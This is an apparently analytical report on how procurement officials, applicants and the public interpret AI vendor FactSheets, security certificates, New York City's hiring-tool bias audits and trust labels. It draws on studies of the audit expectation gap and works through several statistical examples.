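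The table gives some typical answers from the forms.

| Vendor's answer | What a buyer can conclude | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | By the vendor's account, its own staff ran a test and nine answers in ten passed | The questions, how many there were, and who marked the answers |
| "High accuracy", based on internal tests and customer feedback | The vendor is satisfied with its product | Any result at all |
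| Precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% | By the vendor's own measure, about one answer in five falls short | How the vendor tested, and what the bad answers looked like |
| Report-writing time cut by 70 to 90 percent | Some users may write reports faster | How many errors the reports contain, and how long checking them takes |
| Word error rate, with no figure | The vendor knows a standard measure for speech transcription | The figure, for speakers like the city's residents |
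| Training images "collected with proprietary methods" | Almost nothing | Whether the images resemble the city's own streets |

The 90 percent figure comes without a sample size. If it is based on 18 correct answers out of 20, the true rate for similar questions could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. An accuracy figure can be even less informative for a tool that searches for something rare. For example, if one photograph in ten shows a derelict building, a tool that never flags anything is 90 percent accurate.

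The vendor that reported 79.5 percent gave the most useful answer in the table, but that figure probably looks worse to a panel than a rival's "high accuracy". A buyer who prefers the rival on that basis is falsely reassured by the vague answer and falsely alarmed by the candid one.

A score on the rubric measures how much a vendor disclosed, not how well the product works. The developer of Pip, the fictional school chatbot, would earn a 2 by reporting Pip's 97 percent refusal rate. It could earn a 3 by also explaining how its staff ran the test and when they would repeat it. Those details would not strengthen the evidence, but they would let a buyer see how weak it is.

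### Three purposes for one form

Vendors completed the form partly to draw attention to their products. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers were satisfied with promotional material. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know how a tool would solve the problem and had no interest in how it worked. Many answers suit such readers, with vendors promising to "revolutionize government operations" or to provide "tireless, and patient support".

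Agencies also wanted to judge quality, and the coalition had introduced the form to provide evidence that a system suits an agency and is safe to use there. Most vendors supported stricter evaluation in principle because it could help them stand out from weaker competitors.

Both groups hoped the form would start a working relationship. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted that the question wasn't a "gotcha".

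An answer written to attract customers can mislead a reader who is checking quality. When a vendor lists its 70 to 90 percent saving in report-writing time under "Performance Metrics" on a procurement form, a hurried official may think the number measures how often the reports are right, even if the vendor wrote nothing false. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that such forms can create an appearance of disclosure without giving buyers anything they can verify.

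Vendors who want a long relationship with an agency still have reasons to disclose little. American public records laws let anyone request documents a government holds, and one vendor expected its answers to end up "right into your competitor's hands". Many products also run on another company's model, so their vendors don't know what data it was trained on. A buyer who treats every blank answer as a sign of danger will therefore raise false alarms. A blank answer on performance is harder to excuse, because a vendor can count how often its chatbot answers correctly even if the chatbot runs on another company's model.

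### SOC 2 and ISO certificates as stand-ins

Agencies that can't judge a vendor's tests often look for a certificate instead. Kuehnert and colleagues report that they use SOC 2 reports and ISO standards as a rough guide to whether a company is well run. The FactSheet encourages this by requiring vendors to list their data protection certifications. The coalition's examples include SOC 2, but also HIPAA and FERPA, which are American federal laws on health and education records, so a vendor that lists either one is claiming to obey the law.

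| Document | Issuer | What the examiner checks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | A company's controls for protecting the systems and data it handles for customers | Whether the AI gives correct or unbiased answers |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | How an organisation manages information security risks | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How an organisation manages its AI work, including responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether a particular product performs well enough for a particular job |

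A SOC 2 report always covers security. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. This last term could easily mislead a buyer of AI, because the accountants examine the company's controls and don't check whether a chatbot's answers are correct. In a Type 1 report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. A vendor that writes only "SOC 2" on its FactSheet leaves out the type, the dates, which criteria applied and any exceptions the accountants found.

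A buyer who reads a recent Type 2 report with no exceptions can reasonably conclude that the vendor looks after data with some care. This matters because a leak of residents' records is a serious harm, but a chatbot running on secure servers can still invent a parking rule. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the easiest to read too much into because it concerns AI, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, not the quality of what it sells. Buyers can also read too much into a missing certificate, since a three-person company may lack one only because audits are expensive.

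Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a given setting. Their interviews show that agencies rely on certificates, but not how much officials infer from them beyond the vendor's good internal practices. Measuring that would take an experiment like those researchers have run on certification marks.

### What a weak answer is good for

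Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is useful despite these scores, because an agency can respond to a weak answer by asking a better question. They disagree that it does harm by making bad evidence look official. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who the reviewers are, how many cases each one handles in an hour, and how often they overrule the system. Another vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". The agency could describe its own use and ask for results on that.

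This is a good defence of the form as the start of a conversation, and it fits the story of the vendor who trusted the privacy specialist. But it requires the buyer to notice a weak answer, know what to ask next, and have enough authority to halt the purchase if no answer comes. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies not to rely on the forms for technical assessment, and to add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own. They also advise the coalition against basing a quality mark solely on what vendors write. They had asked interviewees about a badge with tiers based on the quality of a vendor's FactSheet, a scheme in which a vendor could earn a high tier by describing a poor test well.

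The scores are better evidence about the forms than about the people who read them. The researchers chose expert scorers because procurement staff might lack the knowledge to assess technical claims. If specialists can't tell from a form how well a system performs, an official with only the form can't either. But the scores don't show what officials believed after reading a form, and a wary official may have correctly concluded that the vendor had shown nothing. The interviews help only partly, because they cover how people use the forms rather than what they concluded about a particular product. No experiment appears to have given completed FactSheets to procurement staff and recorded their conclusions.

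The sample probably makes vendors look more open than they are, since all the companies in it volunteered to complete a form. Members of the research team also volunteered in the coalition, which gave them access but makes them less detached than outsiders would be.

### City staff who don't know what a good number is

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Three of the researchers also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The sample leans towards large cities, which are likely to have more specialists than small ones.

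Some staff had learned what to ask but not how to judge the reply. Jennifer, a privacy manager in a large city, said that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value and then wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for, and no value of it is good in general. If a tool predicts how many days a building permit will take, its typical error is

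standard deviation of the waiting times × √(1 − R²)

With an R-squared of 0.8, predictions would typically be off by about 13 days in a city whose waiting times have a standard deviation of 30 days, and by about 2 days if the standard deviation were 5 days. Jennifer would also have to decide how large an error her city could accept, which the vendor can't do for her. She and two colleagues in the study wanted clear thresholds, but reform groups had deliberately left those to each city.

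The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, includes a specimen answer from an invented company whose software recognises sounds. Its performance box lists a mean average precision of 0.357, an area under the curve of 0.968 and a d-prime of 2.621. An untrained official might think the first figure very poor and the second excellent, although both describe the same model. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a recording containing a given sound above one without it. Mean average precision drops when wrong recordings rank near the top of the list, which happens easily if the sound is rare. The d-prime appears to be the area under the curve converted to another scale, so it adds no information. The specimen does not indicate which figure should matter to a city or what level would be enough.

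Some city staff never asked vendors for basic facts about the AI they were buying. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information, and the risk was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Sales demonstrations strongly influenced what cities believed about AI, and vendors often left out basic facts unless somebody requested them. When staff did, vendors frequently claimed that the information was their intellectual property. In three interviews, employees said vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group.

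The outcome depended on who had the power to reject a purchase. Rebecca, who headed data and analytics in one city, turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary", because city policy did not accept that answer. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead with vendors that had failed to meet the city's standards. Those cities relied on the products even though their staff had understood the summary, or the lack of one, and didn't trust it.

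Many purchases also bypass the FactSheet, so better questions on it would not affect them. Employees can often buy cheap software with a city payment card, sign up for a free tool, or join a contract that another government has negotiated. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI by routes like these, without a formal competition.

When vendors offered no evidence after a sale, some cities produced their own. One city's gunshot detection vendor shared neither performance results nor advice on measuring performance, so city staff designed their own metrics. But seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring and auditing were the vendor's job. State governments may be no better placed than cities to do this work. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) covers a survey by NASCIO, the association of state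 chief information officers, which found that many new AI leadership posts lack staff, money and authority.

### English councils

British evidence supports the same conclusion, though it also comes from interviews. *Spending wisely* (2024), by the London think tank the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. The researchers heard that local government buyers often rely mostly on suppliers' claims, and that councils increasingly leave suppliers to evaluate their own products. Participants with AI expertise thought many buyers lacked the skills to interpret the technical information in a bid.

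English councils often buy from frameworks, which are lists of approved suppliers that central government and others maintain. Buyers and suppliers told the institute that the frameworks do not make clear whether or how anyone has vetted the products. An official who assumes that a listed chatbot has passed a technical test therefore has no clear basis for doing so. Some vendors also exaggerated how widely and successfully other councils used their products, and got away with it because councils share so little information. An official with no technical training could expose such a claim by phoning one of those councils.

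The institute's interviewees included suppliers, regulators and academics as well as buyers, and the report doesn't give the number who held each view. It therefore shows that these problems occur but not how often they do. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide for councils, also states that buying staff need more support to question AI companies, but it draws partly on the institute's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

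### Hospitals that run their own tests

Hospitals have an advantage over most city departments, because they can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 62.6 percent of the hospitals adopting predictive tools in 2023 reported evaluating the accuracy of all or most of them, and 45 percent reported evaluating bias. In 2024 the figures were 70.7 and 56.9 percent. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the wording of a national survey in which hospitals reported how many of their predictive tools they had evaluated with their own patients' data. A vendor's internal testing can't supply this kind of evidence.

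Even so, nearly three in ten of the adopting hospitals in 2024 did not report checking the accuracy of most of their models. The hospitals also reported these figures themselves, and they could report a check whether it was careful or cursory.

In interviews for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, European clinicians and other potential users said they wanted vendors to explain what a tool adds to the best existing method. The FactSheet has no such question. A city could learn from it that a translation tool is 92 percent accurate, but not whether the city's current translators do better. In Britain, participants in a workshop for *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* suggested that National Health Service frameworks should hold vendors' model cards and clinical evidence in one place. Hospitals would then not have to request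 them separately, but the figures would still come from the vendors.

McLeod Health, an American health system, used published information only to draw up a shortlist. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how it chose software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Staff started with vendors listed in two industry directories and excluded those that raised concerns about data security, financial stability or the ability to grow. The four remaining vendors each had to perform in a live simulation with clinicians from general practice, medical specialties and surgery. A 90-day pilot followed in October 2024. Few city departments could afford all of that, but a panel that already invites three vendors to give demonstrations could replace their prepared examples with 50 questions from the city's residents.

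## Audit summaries and the audit expectation gap

An outside audit addresses the main weakness of vendors' forms because someone other than the seller examines the evidence. But readers can still take "audited" to mean much more than the auditor found.

An auditor checks something against a set of rules and reports how well it complies. The report's findings are limited by its scope (which system, which behaviour and whose data), its criteria (the rules), its level of confidence and its date. An auditor of Pip, the invented school chatbot, might state with high confidence that version 2.3 refused at least 95 percent of the harmful requests in an agreed test in March. A head teacher who hears only that Pip is "independently audited" may suppose that the auditor checked Pip's history answers, applied a standard of child safety, was certain of the result, and would also audit version 2.4.

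### The gap in financial auditing

Accountants have argued about this kind of misreading for half a century. C. D. Liggio used the phrase "expectation gap" in the title of a 1974 article and called the gap the accountant's Waterloo. For readers of summaries, the gap is the difference between what auditors attest and what the public thinks they attest. Brenda Porter, who surveyed financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand in 1989, defined it more broadly as the difference between what society expects of auditors and how well it thinks they perform. Her definition therefore includes complaints about auditors as well as misunderstandings of them.

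Porter asked about 30 duties that an auditor might have and divided the gap into three parts. The shares below come from *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of several decades of research.

| Part of the gap | Share in Porter's study | What it might look like for Pip |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations | 34% | Parents expect the auditor to guarantee that Pip will never upset a child |
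| Weak standards | 50% | Parents reasonably expect a test of long conversations, but the rules require only single messages |
| Poor performance | 16% | The rules require pupils' messages, and the auditor uses messages written by adults |

The shares measure how much each part adds to the total gap, not how many people hold each view. A 2017 study in Libya found almost the same split. Later work by Porter and a colleague found that unreasonable expectations mattered most in Britain and weak standards in New Zealand. The auditing profession has tended to blame the gap on public misunderstanding, but misunderstanding explains only about a third of the gap in Porter's original study, and teaching readers what an audit is would not reduce the rest.

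Readers misunderstand both the confidence and the scope of audits. In a 1994 survey of American investors, 47 percent wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no serious errors, and 71 percent wanted the same assurance about fraud. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance. These figures are weak evidence of misreading, because investors can want certainty without believing they have it. More directly, a 2012 study found that many professional and amateur investors thought auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they hadn't. A visitor to an AI company's website could make the same mistake about claims that appear next to an audit.

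Longer reports have had mixed results. In a British experiment from 1991, an expanded audit report changed what business students believed, but it also raised their expectations about matters it didn't mention. Rewording the report in Australia removed some differences between auditors and readers and created others. Quick also warns that readers may mistake a section on the difficult parts of an audit for criticism of the accounts.

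Most of this research uses surveys to compare other people's answers with auditors'. Auditors are an imperfect benchmark, since a German study from 2014 found that they were not fully aware of their own responsibilities.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as that the accounts are true and fair. For limited assurance, they do less work and usually report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. That wording resembles a developer's statement that it found no evidence of danger, and the value of both depends on how thoroughly someone looked.

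Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested whether readers notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Each participant saw one kind of report, and some versions included a statement contrasting the amount of evidence and the level of assurance in the two kinds. The researchers also measured how much participants already knew about assurance.

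The rules at the time required the contrasting statement only in limited assurance reports. With the reports written that way, only the better-informed participants could tell the two levels apart, even though the limited assurance report explained the difference. The proposed experiment on Pip would look for this kind of insensitivity to evidence. The result doesn't establish the direction of the error, because the less-informed participants could have trusted the limited assurance report too much or the reasonable assurance report too little.

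In another experiment, nonprofessional investors found the greenhouse gas figures in companies' social responsibility reports about equally credible whether an accountant had given reasonable assurance, limited assurance or a mixture of the two. Their views of the whole report's reliability varied more.

Neither experiment involved AI, so the size of any effect on readers of AI audits is unknown. The problem could well be worse for AI audits. Financial auditors work to shared standards and use standard wording, while AI auditors often state no level of confidence, so even a well-informed reader has nothing to compare. But the problem could also be smaller, because people may not extend their long-standing beliefs about accountants to AI auditors.

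### What New York's law requires

The best-documented AI case is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers software that scores, ranks or selects people for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

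The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool puts forward 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants. The impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, meets the audit requirement as fully as one that publishes 1. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the city's audit doesn't test compliance with them. "Audited" therefore means that somebody independent calculated the ratios, not that the tool is fair.

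A low ratio isn't proof of unfairness either. If the rates of 40 and 30 percent came from 100 men and 100 women, the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.51 to 1.10, which includes equal treatment. With 10,000 of each, it would run from about 0.72 to 0.78, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. A ratio of 1 is also weak evidence of quality, since choosing applicants by lottery would score close to 1 while ignoring their qualifications.

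News coverage overstated what the audit would show. An NBC News headline in 2023 announced that companies would "have to prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist". NYU Tandon's *In NYC, companies will have to prove their AI hiring software*, a page from New York University's engineering school, repeats the headline and quotes Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the university's Center for Responsible AI. She welcomed the law but called the audit "very limited" because it does not cover discrimination based on age or disability.

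### What applicants could find

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students act as job seekers and search 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to candidates, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices.

A low count of published audits doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so two firms can use identical software and only one may have to publish an audit. An employer with no published audit might also have no such tool, be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".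 An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses AI or is breaking the law.

The students struggled to recognise audit reports, and only 31 percent of the records they submitted as possible reports were audit reports. The researchers had told them to submit anything plausible, which lowers that figure, but the students also had an hour of training that ordinary applicants lack. None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply, and employers don't have to state that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. This exercise is the closest evidence here on applicants as readers, but it tested whether students could find the audits, not what they concluded from them. An experiment could show applicants a ratio of 0.75 and ask what it means.

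### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports containing 116 audits published up to November 2024. The table sorts likely misreadings into Porter's three parts of the expectation gap, using their findings and one from Wright and colleagues.

| What a reader may assume | What the audits show | Part of the gap |
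|---|---|---|
| The software is free of bias | Ratios for sex and race at one step in hiring | Unreasonable expectation |
| The software met a minimum standard | The law sets none | Weak standard |
| The figures cover every racial group | Auditors may leave out groups under 2% of the data, and 20% of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were missing for this reason | Weak standard |
| The figures describe this employer's applicants | Auditors may pool several employers' data, and readers often can't tell how much is the employer's own | Weak standard |
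| The figures describe real applicants | 16% of reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor generated scores at random | Weak standard and poor performance |
| The auditor followed the formula | 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out | Poor performance or unclear rules |

Random scores are the most serious of these defects because they produce ratios near 1 regardless of how the tool affects real people. Pooling is harder to notice. JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits appeared to contain results from the same underlying analysis.

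For tools that give scores, audits under the law measure the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers rarely set their cut-off there. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with one centred a quarter of a standard deviation below the other. At the median, the lower group's impact ratio is about 0.82, which is above four-fifths. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.60. An accurate audit under the law would report only the first figure.

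Applicants who don't state their sex or race add more uncertainty, and 83 percent of the audits included such applicants. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and 200 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 360 / 1,200 = 0.30, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 200 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.17. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all these applicants belong to one group, and when they spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

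The two research teams' results can look contradictory. Wright and colleagues found only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8, about 2.3 percent, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The samples differ, but so do the units. The earlier sample had about 30 ratios per report. If low ratios occurred at random, the chance that a report contained at least one would be

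1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

A vendor could therefore advertise that 98 percent of results pass, and a journalist could use much the same evidence to write that half of audits show bias. Neither would be lying, but applicants could not learn from either statement how a particular employer treats them.

Published audits probably also show better results than audits overall. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, if not most, hiring tools breach the four-fifths rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that withdrew a report with ratios below 0.8. This evidence is consistent with deliberate concealment but doesn't prove it.

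Some documents also claim more than their evidence supports. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

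### Who checks the audits

Applicants may assume that the city has approved an audit they see online. The New York State Comptroller's staff examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's note to clients, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found little wrong. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. They also phoned the city's helpline to test the complaints system. Most of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints therefore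 doesn't mean that few employers broke the law.

The 17 cases are only potential violations, and the department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt wrote their account for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. Their firm therefore benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

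### Audit Cards

New York's law specifies a few statistics, but a reader also needs to know who did the audit and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist based on 25 earlier papers. An audit card gives the auditors' identity, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, their relationship with the company, and any outside review. For each item, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

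The researchers then examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Some were written by the developers themselves, so the reports are audits only in a broad sense.

| Information | Reports that gave it | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 | Whether they could recognise a dangerous answer |
| Auditors' background | 3 of 20 | Whether they might lean one way |
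| Selection, contracts or conflicts of interest | 3 of 20 | Whether the company could have chosen a lenient auditor |
| Access and resources | 7 of 20 | Whether a clean result came from a month's work or an afternoon's |
| Peer review or quality check before publication | 4 of 20 | Whether anyone else looked for mistakes |
| Conditions under which the findings expire | 0 of 20 | Whether the findings apply to the current version |

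The three reports that covered selection or contracts all came from developers, and they mostly discussed the people hired for human comparisons, not the evaluators. The seven reports by outside organisations (AISI, METR and Apollo Research) scored zero on this item, although independence is the main reason to prefer an outsider. A missing disclosure doesn't show a conflict of interest, and METR explains its payment policy elsewhere. The scores measure only reporting, so a team that admitted to having no review and explained why could receive full marks on the review item.

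Expiry matters because developers change their products. New York's audits expire after a year, but a vendor could retrain its model several times in that time. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state which changes would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial retraining or use in a new setting. Official guidance rarely covers these details. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they checked, eight required or recommended disclosing matters such as auditor selection, and two did so for access and resources.

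They also interviewed ten experts, including people who design evaluations, write reports or study policy. Interviewees said people judge evaluators mostly by reputation. One said report writers may leave out details about the evaluators because they lack time or think the technical content is enough to show quality. Two said policymakers read the reports only at a high level, which is second-hand evidence of how policymakers read them.

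The researchers didn't test whether the cards improve readers' conclusions. The financial research gives some reason for caution, because the expanded report in the British experiment led readers to expect more than it covered.

### Audit washing and the case for imperfect audits

Critics use the term "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for audits that make a product look acceptable without improving it. Gerchick and colleagues list this among the concerns about hiring audits, along with "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the best-looking figures. New York's record shows that both practices are possible. Vendors and auditors have made claims that their audits don't support, but there is little evidence of how often they intended to mislead.

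The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, so lawyers may reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

Wright and colleagues still think the law does some good, because it makes employers find out what their tools do, measure the results and consider whether they need the tools. One company told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. That is only one company, and abandoning the software doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer. No law obliges employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters, and nobody can yet tell from the published audits whether discrimination has fallen.

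A clearer benefit of publication is that outsiders can check the audits. They discovered the random scores, the pooled data and the missing applicants only because employers and vendors had to post audit summaries on their websites. Gerchick and colleagues consider the audits inadequate but recommend strengthening them with a central archive, version numbers, and verdicts based on published rules.

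The harm a weak audit does depends on who relies on it. An audit summary neither falsely reassures nor protects applicants who never find it. The greater risk may be that an employer accepts a vendor's claim that its tool is audited and unbiased. The employer can ask for impact ratios calculated from its own applicants at its own cut-off score, and for the number of people whose sex or race is missing from the data.

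## Labels and certificates

New York's hiring audits gave applicants a few ratios to look at. A label shows only the examiners' decision, as a symbol, letter or colour. Readers can understand the outcome quickly, but they can't see how close the decision was or what the examiners didn't test.

Relying on a label is reasonable for many people. Parents whose school wants to use Pip, the invented chatbot, won't read an audit report, but a label lets them use the judgement of someone who has. How far they should rely on it depends on how often unsuitable systems get the same label, a figure that labels rarely include.

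### Pass marks, grades and facts

| Kind of label | How it might look for Pip | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | "Certified for schools" | Whether Pip passed easily, and whether rivals without the mark failed or never applied |
| Graded label | An amber light on a scale from red to green | Which qualities raised or lowered the grade |
| Facts label | "Refused 97 of 100 harmful requests written by staff; not tested with pupils" | Whether 97 is good enough |

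A facts label shows some of the evidence and leaves readers to judge it. The other two kinds give a verdict, and each loses information in a different way.

A pass mark can turn a small difference in performance into a large difference in results. Suppose a certifier requires at least 95 refusals on 100 harmful requests, drawn at random from a large pool. A system that refuses 97 percent of the whole pool would pass about 92 percent of the time. One that refuses 94 percent falls short but would still pass about 44 percent of the time. If its developer could retest it once without changing anything, its chance of passing would rise to about 69 percent. A system below the standard can therefore get a label without fraud or carelessness.

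A grade can hide a trade-off. If a certifier averages scores for privacy and accuracy, a chatbot that scores 90 on privacy and 50 on accuracy gets the same grade as one that scores 70 on both. A school that worries mostly about wrong answers would want to see the accuracy scores separately.

### How much a label should change a belief

Suppose that 70 percent of the chatbots sold to schools meet a safety requirement. A certifier examines them all and labels 95 percent of those that meet it, along with 60 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 665 sound ones and 180 weak ones then have the label, so the chance that a labelled chatbot meets the requirement is

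(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 0.79

Before seeing the label, a well-informed parent would have estimated a 70 percent chance that a chatbot meets the requirement. The label justifies raising that estimate to 79 percent, so about one labelled chatbot in five still fails.

The figure depends heavily on how many weak systems get through.

| Weak systems that get the label | Chance that a labelled system meets the requirement | Chance that an unlabelled system meets it |
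|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 30% | 88% | 14% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, weak systems get the label as easily as strong ones, so the label carries no information. Anyone who thinks better of a system because of it is reading too much into it. The share of chatbots that meet the requirement also matters. If 30 percent met it and the certifier labelled 60 percent of the weak ones, a labelled chatbot would have only a 40 percent chance of meeting the requirement.

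The last column assumes that the certifier examined every chatbot. Most labels are voluntary, so the developer of an unlabelled chatbot may never have applied for one. If half of all developers applied, regardless of quality, an unlabelled chatbot in the original example would have a 64 percent chance of meeting the requirement, rather than 23 percent. A parent who concluded from the missing label that the chatbot did not meet the requirement would usually be wrong.

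Developers of weak products may also have more reason to apply for a label, because they have a greater need to reassure buyers. If all of them applied but only half the developers of sound products did, a labelled chatbot would meet the requirement about 65 percent of the time, which is below the market average.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist, found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one, based on the ratings of a web-safety service. Visitors could not learn this from the seal. Sites with seals from the Better Business Bureau, which was more selective, did not have the same problem.

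### What people think the requirement is

A label will mislead people who misunderstand what it requires, even if no weak system can get it. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, asked a national sample of adults about drug approval. A substantial minority believed that the US Food and Drug Administration approves only extremely effective drugs, and a smaller group believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The agency weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, and approves many drugs with modest benefits or serious side effects.

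In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) showed 12 people in Switzerland the Digital Trust Label, which the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative developed for digital services. To earn the label, a company volunteers for an audit against 35 criteria and fixes any faults the auditors find. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time. The criteria fall into four groups, and the interviewers asked whether each group's definition matched what the person had expected from its name.

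| Name on the label | Example of what auditors check | Definition matched expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encryption of data in transit | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | Responsible management of users' data | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | Steps to keep the service running | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | Equal treatment, with no price discrimination based on data | 2 of 12 |

Twelve people are too few for a percentage, but the gap between 11 and 2 is hard to ignore.

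On the label, "reliability" refers to whether the service stays available, not whether its answers are right. A buyer could misread it, much as they could misread "processing integrity" in a SOC 2 report. Some interviewees noticed that nothing on the label measured accuracy, and a few thought the label could encourage "blind trust" for that reason. The mismatch between what a buyer might assume and what the label covers resembles the expectation gap in financial auditing.

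### Experiments that varied only the label

Scharowski and colleagues then surveyed 302 people, a sample matched to the Swiss population by age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI (music, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated both again after being told that the systems had earned it.

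| Average rating | Before the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |

All four rises were statistically significant, and 81 percent of people said they would prefer an AI system with a label. Only 55 percent thought the label covered their concerns about AI, which means many people wanted the label even though they did not think it covered everything that concerned them.

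The study used hypothetical systems and didn't vary their quality. There were no test results to check the ratings against, so a nine-point rise could be too much, too little or about right. The design may also have inflated the rise. Everyone rated the systems before and after an explanation of the label, and some people may have raised their scores because they could see what the researchers were studying. No comparison group rated the systems twice without the explanation. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though the researchers state that it had no part in the design or analysis.

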